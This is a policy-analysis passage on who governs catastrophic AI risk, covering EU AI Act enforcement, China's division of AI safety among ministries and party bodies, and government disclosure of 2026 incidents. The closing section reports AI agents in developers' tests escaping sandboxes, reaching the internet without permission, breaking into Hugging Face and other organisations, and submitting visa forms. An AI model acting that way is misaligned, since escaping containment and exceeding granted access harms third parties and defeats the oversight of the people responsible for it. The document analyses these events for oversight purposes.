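Unlike the United States and Britain, the European Union has a law that makes a public body responsible for the risks of the most capable AI models. The AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to examine these models, fine their developers and have models taken off the European market. The Commission's AI Office carries out this work. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or recalled a model.

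### Which models count

The act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm to health, safety or society across the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and problems in controlling autonomous models. The AI Office's job therefore includes loss of control, though systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk and also covers large-scale discrimination and disinformation.

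*Article 51* of the act covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's online text. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing. Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model does not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

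Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after their model meets the condition or they learn that it will. A company that has decided on a very large training run should therefore notify the Commission before the model is finished.

According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, all makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The guide *EU AI Act* lists four more duties for developers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attackers. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties and includes loss of control among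 the risks they must assess. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the act's duties still apply to it.

### From a request to a recall

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a European Commission Q&A (2025).

For the first year the Commission could not enforce the rules, and it planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists during that time (Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025)). But it did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)), so it had no panel for ten of the twelve months.

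The main powers all took effect on 2 August 2026. For example, if the AI Office suspects that a chatbot on sale in Europe can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand the developer's test reports and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If the reports do not settle the question, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or bring in independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, where the national governments are represented, but does not need the board's consent. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for its source code.

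If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The developer can instead offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The company has a right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

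A fine of this size would hurt, but a company that expected to earn much more from a model might pay it. The act also sets higher maximum fines for some other offences. For example, since 2 December 2026, a company that sells an app for making fake nude images of real people has risked a fine of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

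Under the act, a developer that has done its own assessment can release a model without the Commission's permission. The AI Office has to find any problems afterwards or during its regular talks with the company.

### How Europe agreed to this

These powers are the best evidence so far against the prediction that a new AI body will get a mandate to study or advise but no power to stop a model. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and argued for codes of conduct instead. The final law kept the binding rules but allowed companies to use a code to show that they comply.

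Scharpf's account of vetoes still holds, though, because the three governments had dropped their opposition by the time all 27 member states approved the text in early 2024. The EU can also pass such laws by a qualified majority, so none of the three could have blocked it alone.

### Who supervises what

The AI Office supervises models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the finished products that people use (European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*). If a Dutch company uses an American model to build software that sorts job applications, the Dutch authorities check the software and the AI Office checks the model. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

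This left an overlap where one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The original rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office power over such products without excluding the national authorities. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Article 75* now makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these products and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

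The exception that matters for catastrophic risk is AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water. National authorities still supervise it, even if the same company made both the system and the model. If OpenAI sold a program for managing a power grid, the AI Office would supervise the model inside it and a national authority would supervise the program.

| Body | Task | Main limit |
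|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, and most systems that a company builds on its own model | Acts as part of the Commission |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems, including those in critical infrastructure | Cannot enforce the rules on models |
| AI Board | Advises the Commission and coordinates national governments | Cannot veto an evaluation |
| Scientific panel | Warns the AI Office about systemic risks | Cannot order an evaluation |

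A national authority that suspects a product like ChatGPT of breaking the rules can still ask the AI Office to look into it, though Landau would have regretted the loss of a second examiner. The office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give reasons if it will not. The Omnibus also postponed most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. It did not change the Commission's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while lawmakers were still negotiating.

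The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of the member states. A model on general sale is still covered if an army also buys it. But if a developer adapts that model into a targeting system for a single defence ministry, the AI Office has no authority over that system.

The scientific panel's most important job is to send "qualified alerts" about models that may pose a systemic risk. An alert gives the AI Office a clear reason to evaluate a model even if the developer's paperwork is in order. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026 (European Commission). It first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

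### Seventy-one people

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but most of them do not supervise models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71. The Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027. That would still leave the units well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

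The Commission sent its first questions about safety to about 10 companies, so the safety unit has roughly four people per company. Most of these companies have several models and replace them every few months. By mid-2025, developers around the world had trained more than 30 models above the act's threshold. Britain's AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the safety unit.

Hiring has been slow. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had recruited good researchers but had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed the adviser, who supports model testing.

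The office's funding is harder to measure because the office is part of a larger Commission department and spends some of its money on promoting AI. The Commission initially set aside about €46.5 million for the office. In 2025, the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing, including tests for loss of control.

The office can partly make up for its small staff by making companies do more of the work. Providers of very capable models have to use outside experts to test them, and the Commission sent companies guidance on how those tests should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. This is sensible, but if the developer chooses and pays the experts, the office still needs enough people of its own to recognise a poor evaluation.

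### What the office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Besides the safety questions, the office sent about 20 companies questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In particular, the office asked whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

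The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Commission distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision. In practice the companies still had to answer, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request or for giving misleading information. By November every company had replied, according to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner.

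On 6 November the office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, as reported in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although the act requires developers to report serious incidents.

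In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies, which may overstate how far the case had gone. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that it was also possible to open investigations (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

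This cautious pace is deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Companies probably tell a regulator more when they do not expect every admission to lead to a fine, but the talks may continue while the model stays on sale. It is too early to call four months of letters a failure, because the Commission only set out its detailed procedures for evaluations and fines in a regulation that took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

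### Models that never reach the market

The act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during companies' internal tests, and some lawyers think the act did not cover them.

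A Commission official partly disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). No court has ruled on this reading. Even if it is right, the AI Office, which is supposed to prevent developers from losing control of their models, would have no authority over a test until that had already happened.

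The office has some influence earlier. Developers must notify it of very large models in advance, and before demanding access to a model, it can discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer. These powers work when a company plans to sell the model in Europe. If a developer used its most capable model only in-house, to build the next one, and never offered it in Europe, the act would give the office little power over it.

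### American models and American pressure

The act can apply to developers outside the EU, where most frontier developers are based, and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. But the AI Office cannot station inspectors in a Californian laboratory the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at power plants. The act's articles on models provide for documents and remote access, but do not mention visits to a developer's premises.

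A company can also delay or withhold a model's release in Europe. That would protect Europeans from some misuse, but an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European hospital, or to make a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

The US government could also obstruct the AI Office directly. If it repeated its June order against Anthropic, the company might need an American licence before it could let the AI Office's European experts examine a model. Without one, Anthropic could be fined in Europe for refusing access or break American law by granting it. The White House has asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which suggests that this problem is realistic.

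The AI Office also faces political pressure from the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office. Because the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, a recall of an American model would be hard to separate from a dispute about cars or steel. An independent agency could at least claim that trade had not influenced its decision.

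### Promoting what it polices

Only two of the AI Office's six units mainly enforce rules. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for public benefit, and health (European Commission). The office has also helped European AI companies find customers through its *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*.

In October 2026 Virkkunen warned that intense competition might lead companies to release products without enough testing. She also said the most important thing was to develop European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. EU leaders showed similar priorities when they met in Dublin on 13 November. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports plans to raise about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, and the leaders agreed to discuss AI again in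 February 2027.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks for now, because the models that worry the AI Office most are American and supervising them strictly does little harm to European companies. It will be harder to manage if a European developer such as Mistral builds a model that the Commission's programmes helped fund, and the safety unit finds something wrong with it. Wilson's work on core missions suggests that the safety unit would then be arguing against most of its own office. American officials could also accuse the Commission of using safety rules to help European competitors, even when the safety concern was real.

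Some member states think the EU needs to prepare for AI emergencies as well as regulate models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that before the Dublin meeting, Finland and Estonia asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases where developers lose control of their models. The AI Office can ask a developer what happened, but if an escaped model were attacking networks in several countries, someone would also have to coordinate the defence.

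### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** The Commission, through the AI Office, has a lasting legal duty to supervise the most capable models, and this includes loss of control. The duty covers models on the EU market and leaves out purely military systems.

2. **Who has a right to the facts?** The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses or misleads it. Its rights over models still under test are disputed.

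3. **Who may stop or change a model?** The Commission can ask a developer to fix, restrict or recall a model in Europe, and can fine it for refusing. It had not publicly used this power, and it cannot stop a model from running in another country.

4. **Who has the staff and the money?** The AI Office has 71 people in the two units that matter most, with more posts due in 2027. They are few for the number of models.

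5. **Who answers for failure?** Virkkunen answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission but not her alone. The courts can review a fine. If the scientific panel warned of a dangerous model and the Commission did nothing, the act would not set a deadline for it to explain why.

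## How China divides AI safety among ministries and party bodies

Chinese officials can shut down a technology company's product more easily than officials in Washington, London or Brussels can. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi a few days after the company sold shares in New York. A year later the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion). Yet no published Chinese rule clearly makes a named body responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, and the officials who discuss that risk with Washington are not the ones who register models in China. This suggests that a lack of power over developers is not the only reason governments neglect the risk.

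### Who does what

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Without such a law, the main binding text is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other bodies in July 2023. The measures require each department to manage AI according to its existing duties, similar to how Britain left AI to its sector regulators.

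| Body | Main work on AI | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers public AI services and enforces content rules | Cybersecurity Law (2017), Interim Measures (2023) |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry, licenses telecoms firms, develops technical standards | Telecommunications Regulations (2000), Interim Measures |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Supports research and oversees ethics reviews | Science and Technology Progress Law (revised 2021), ethics review measures (2023) |
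| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment, including in computing centres | Duties set by the State Council, Interim Measures |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates cybercrime and inspects networks | Cybersecurity Law, Interim Measures |
| Ministry of State Security | Counters foreign spies | National Intelligence Law (2017), Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) |

CAC has the strongest powers over models. A company must pass a security assessment and register with CAC if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This rule covers most chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Officials can ask a company where its training data came from and how its model works, and can have the service suspended.

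The assessment reflects CAC's core mission of controlling information online. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. None of the 31 was about a model escaping its operators' control. The model had to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. That threshold would be too low for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, though it may be adequate for a chatbot that sometimes says something politically awkward.

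The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the most capable model in a Chinese laboratory could run for months without registration. The EU's AI Act has much the same gap. Like every other regulator, CAC cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

Since December 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics rules have required outside experts to conduct a second review of research on some highly autonomous decision-making systems if the systems could endanger safety or health. This is one of the few binding Chinese rules that could catch a dangerous model before its release. But the developer's own ethics committee conducts the first review. The rules also cover fields such as gene editing and brain implants, so reviewers who are used to asking about patients' consent may not know what to ask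 about a model that conceals its actions.

### The commissions above the ministries

Chinese ministries hold the same rank and cannot give one another binding orders. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) describes how this forces officials to bargain or take disputes to someone more senior. Ministries can block one another, much as the German departments Scharpf studied did, even though the country looks centralised from outside.

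The Communist Party places commissions of senior leaders above the ministries to coordinate them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs. The science ministry serves as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, headed by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Xi also chairs the Central National Security Commission. The 2015 National Security Law makes a "central" leading body responsible for coordinating security policy, but the other two commissions get their authority mainly from party decisions.

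China has the kind of leader Scharpf recommended, one who can impose a decision on the negotiators. If Xi made one body responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, the ministries would have to accept it. But that risk could belong to any of the three commissions, since it concerns networks, science and national security, and they publish very little about how they divide their work.

### Catastrophe in official texts

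Chinese officials have written about loss of control for at least as long as most of their Western counterparts. In 2024, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, hoping to build agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. The framework includes the possibility that AI might one day become self-aware and escape human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this first version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

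The second version, released in September 2025, is more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. It also adds a principle on preventing loss of control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covers catastrophic risk in more depth, including a "loss of control" over the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase refers to people obtaining weapons knowledge, so searching Chinese documents for "loss of control" will find passages about misuse as well as runaway AI.

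The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. It sorts its advice by who develops, provides or uses AI, not by which ministry should step in. According to China Daily, CNCERT/CC, a national emergency response team for computer networks, developed the second version with research institutes and companies. CNCERT/CC works under CAC and already deals with cyberattacks, which, along with its role in the framework, would make it a natural place to report an escaped model.

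Two texts carry more weight. In February 2025 the party and the State Council issued a revised national emergency response plan that mentions AI safety alongside more familiar dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials have to prepare for the dangers in the plan, but including AI safety doesn't by itself give any ministry the information or power to deal with an escaped model. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits "the state" to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety regulation, but doesn't specify which part of the state has to do this.

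China's leaders have mostly expressed aspirations for AI safety. At Davos in January 2025, Ding compared AI to a car that nobody should drive fast without reliable brakes. That April, Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In July, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, which released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how anyone would carry out the proposals.

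Xi's list comes close to describing what a body responsible for the risk would do, but he did not publicly assign that work to anyone. Companies that offer chatbots, by contrast, know exactly where to register. This fits the prediction that loss of control gets a lasting owner only when a leader names one and funds it. It fits less well with the prediction that established bodies will ignore the risk until an order or an incident pushes them, because TC260 and CNCERT/CC were writing about loss of control well before the break-ins of 2026. However, neither publicly asked for a permanent duty to deal with it.

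### An institute without a building

China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, at least in name, called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as the government's apparent response to those institutes, in time for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. China was not a founding member of the international network of institutes.

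According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, CnAISDA's founding members were:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- **Think tanks tied to the government:** the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

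The last two work closely with the industry ministry. CnAISDA said it had the government's backing, but no government representative had publicly confirmed this when it launched.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that CnAISDA's Chinese name calls it a "network" rather than an "association", which is a better description. Its founders joined existing centres of expertise, as Canada and France did, instead of creating an agency. Its official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where many of its leading staff also work. Britain's AISI employs testers from its own budget, whereas the many good researchers at CnAISDA's member institutions answer to their own universities and laboratories. CnAISDA also cannot order a company to hand over a model.

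CnAISDA is still useful as a contact for foreign researchers who want to talk about testing. According to Concordia AI, it also ran the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called CnAISDA's emergence pivotal, but thought that much depended on how it handled substantial challenges at home. It probably influences officials more through its members' personal standing than through any formal role.

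### Who speaks for China?

Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that a Foreign Ministry official led China's delegation to the first official AI talks with the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024. The delegation also included CAC, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and the office of the party's foreign affairs commission. The State Department and the National Security Council led for the United States.

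During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported by Gong (2026) in *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*. In early September, it was still unclear who would lead the talks for China. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (The Korea Times, 2026) cited a source who said it could be Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks with Washington, but that China might consider alternatives such as Ding, who heads the science commission.

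He Lifeng leads China's side of the AI dialogue with the United States. He met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September for trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of the meeting in one sentence. When a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about it two days later, the spokesman referred specific questions to "the competent authorities", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM responds to questions on AI governance, China-US trade consultations*. The Commerce Ministry then said that the AI dialogue was part of the trade consultations that He Lifeng and Bessent lead. It also confirmed that the two sides would hold another session before the end of November and set up a channel for AI incidents (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

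The Foreign Ministry still spoke about the subject on the same day as the Commerce Ministry's statement. Its spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and called the talks with Washington an "inter-governmental dialogue" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House instead called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

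Bessent's role on the American side was just as odd. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But the Treasury cannot make a developer report anything, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon was responsible for the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting.

Using trade negotiators has some advantages. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent know each other, have direct access to their presidents and can meet without weeks of preparation. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips. If a Chinese model escaped a week before a trade deal, He Lifeng would have a good reason to keep quiet, and Bessent would have a good reason to use the news as leverage if he heard it first.

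### An incident on the hotline

Suppose an AI agent being tested at a Chinese company escapes and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chicago. American officials would first want to know whether the attack was deliberate. Vice Premier He Lifeng could tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it was an accident, but only if someone had told him. The company would know first, then perhaps the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) or the police, and each would have to decide that the news was worth reporting to higher officials.

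Since November 2025, CAC has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. If the agent damaged a hospital in Shanghai, officials would probably hear of it that day. It is less clear whether the company would have to report damage to a hospital in Chicago, or an escape that had not yet caused any damage.

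Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. He also thought the channel would need its own technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" at all, since the word could cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

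Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* relays an October post by a social media account of the state broadcaster, which cited members of the Chinese team. According to the post, the next session should settle which risks count as major and which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control. It should also set rules for what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. This is more specific than anything the White House had published. The post is not an official position, though Beijing often uses such accounts to float one.

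Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, had said much the same in October (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). The next session of the China-US AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

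### How much outsiders can know

CAC publishes its rules and lists the services it has registered, so outsiders can describe its role fairly well. They know much less about the party commissions and the security ministries. The Ministry of State Security, for example, may have a team that tests frontier models for signs of deception, and it would have no reason to announce one. The lack of a publicly named body responsible for loss of control over AI is therefore weaker evidence that no one has the job in China than it would be in Britain, where MPs can ask a minister about it and journalists can find former officials who will talk.

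The Chinese state is powerful, but it may still have no body responsible for catastrophic AI risk, even in secret. Officials have their own reasons to avoid the task. A local official who reports an escaped model may embarrass a company that his province has spent years promoting, and a ministry that takes responsibility for the risk will be blamed if something goes wrong. China built a national system for reporting unusual infections after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and its government had ample power to act. Yet after doctors in Wuhan warned one another about a new pneumonia in December 2019, the police reprimanded some of them for spreading rumours.

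China therefore probably has a different gap from Washington's. Its officials could stop a dangerous service within hours of deciding to, but it is doubtful whether anyone is both responsible for looking for loss of control and able to report bad news to the people who decide.

### Answers to the five questions, December 2026

1. **Who must watch the risk?** CAC must watch public AI services, mainly for harmful content. No published rule clearly gives a named body the duty to watch for loss of control. Outsiders cannot establish whether a party commission or a security ministry has a secret one.

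2. **Who has a right to the facts?** CAC can question companies that offer AI to the public, and operators must report serious cyber incidents. The rules are much weaker for models that stay inside a laboratory. In practice a company would find it hard to refuse any senior official who asked.

3. **Who may stop or change a model?** CAC can suspend a public service and has shown with Didi that it will act against a large company. Party leaders could almost certainly stop internal work too, though no published procedure says how they would decide to. Nobody can recall open weights.

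4. **Who has the staff and the money?** CNCERT/CC, the state-backed laboratories and CnAISDA's members have real expertise. How many of their people work on catastrophic risk, and on what budget, cannot be established from public sources.

5. **Who answers for failure?** Officials answer to the party, which can dismiss or prosecute them, but neither voters nor an independent parliament can make them explain themselves. He Lifeng leads the talks with Washington and does not run the agency that registers models, so an American official would know whom to telephone but not whom to hold responsible.

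## What governments were told about AI agents' break-ins in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other people's computer systems, mostly during internal tests, and governments often learned of it weeks or months later. A developer can read the logs of a model's training and tests, and see how its staff use the model, before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Officials see this information only if the company shares it or a law requires the company to.

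### What a company can keep to itself

Officials may not know what a model can do, such as find flaws in a bank's software. They may also not know what it has already done, including in tests that no outsider saw, or what its developer plans to do next, such as a much larger training run.

Each of these needs a different remedy. A government can discover capabilities by testing the model, as CAISI and AISI do under voluntary agreements. It needs companies to give advance notice of their plans, as Biden's 2023 order required. Evidence of a model's conduct is mainly in the developer's logs, so an outside tester who gets a fresh copy of the model a month later will usually learn nothing about that conduct. The companies also employ many of the people who could interpret those logs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) therefore supports laws that let companies design their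 own safety practices but give public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and wants something slightly different. Here the principal is the public, through its government, and the agent is the developer (the term has nothing to do with AI agents). The government wants to hear about all serious incidents, but the developer learns of them first. Reporting an incident may bring the developer lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed launch, while staying silent does it no harm unless somebody finds out.

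Suppose an honest report would cost the company R. If it stays silent, officials find out anyway with probability p, and the company then pays R plus a fine F for concealment. Silence costs p × (R + F) on average, so a company that cares only about money will report when R is smaller than that. If R is $50 million, the fine must exceed $450 million when p is 10%, but about $6 million is enough when p is 90%.

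Companies can be pushed to reveal bad news by the fear that others will assume the worst, but only if others know there is something to reveal. If buyers know that a seller has an inspection report on his car, they assume the worst when he refuses to show it, so most sellers show it. In August 2026 nobody in Canberra knew that OpenAI had anything to disclose, so its silence looked no different from any other company's.

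The calculation also holds only if the company knows about the incident. A heavy fine for hiding known incidents could even discourage the company from searching its logs.

### Who knew, and when

The table covers the main cases that became public by November 2026, along with the visa applications that Anthropic's test model submitted. "Unclear" means the date cannot be determined from the companies' accounts and the press reports discussed below.

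| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from May | Hugging Face told the FBI by 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | Early September |
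| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic, US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | October |
| Meta, outside organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-September |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. This supports the prediction that a second body helps when it has its own access to the facts, although Hugging Face was the victim, not a regulator.

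OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice. In its August technical report, the company says an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

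In early July, the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. Thompson's problem of many hands can therefore arise inside a company too. A law that sets a reporting deadline from the date of "discovery" would help little, because OpenAI could reasonably argue that it discovered the break-in on 20 July.

It is unclear when OpenAI first told the US government. Rozen reported for Reuters that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed. That day The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal agencies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

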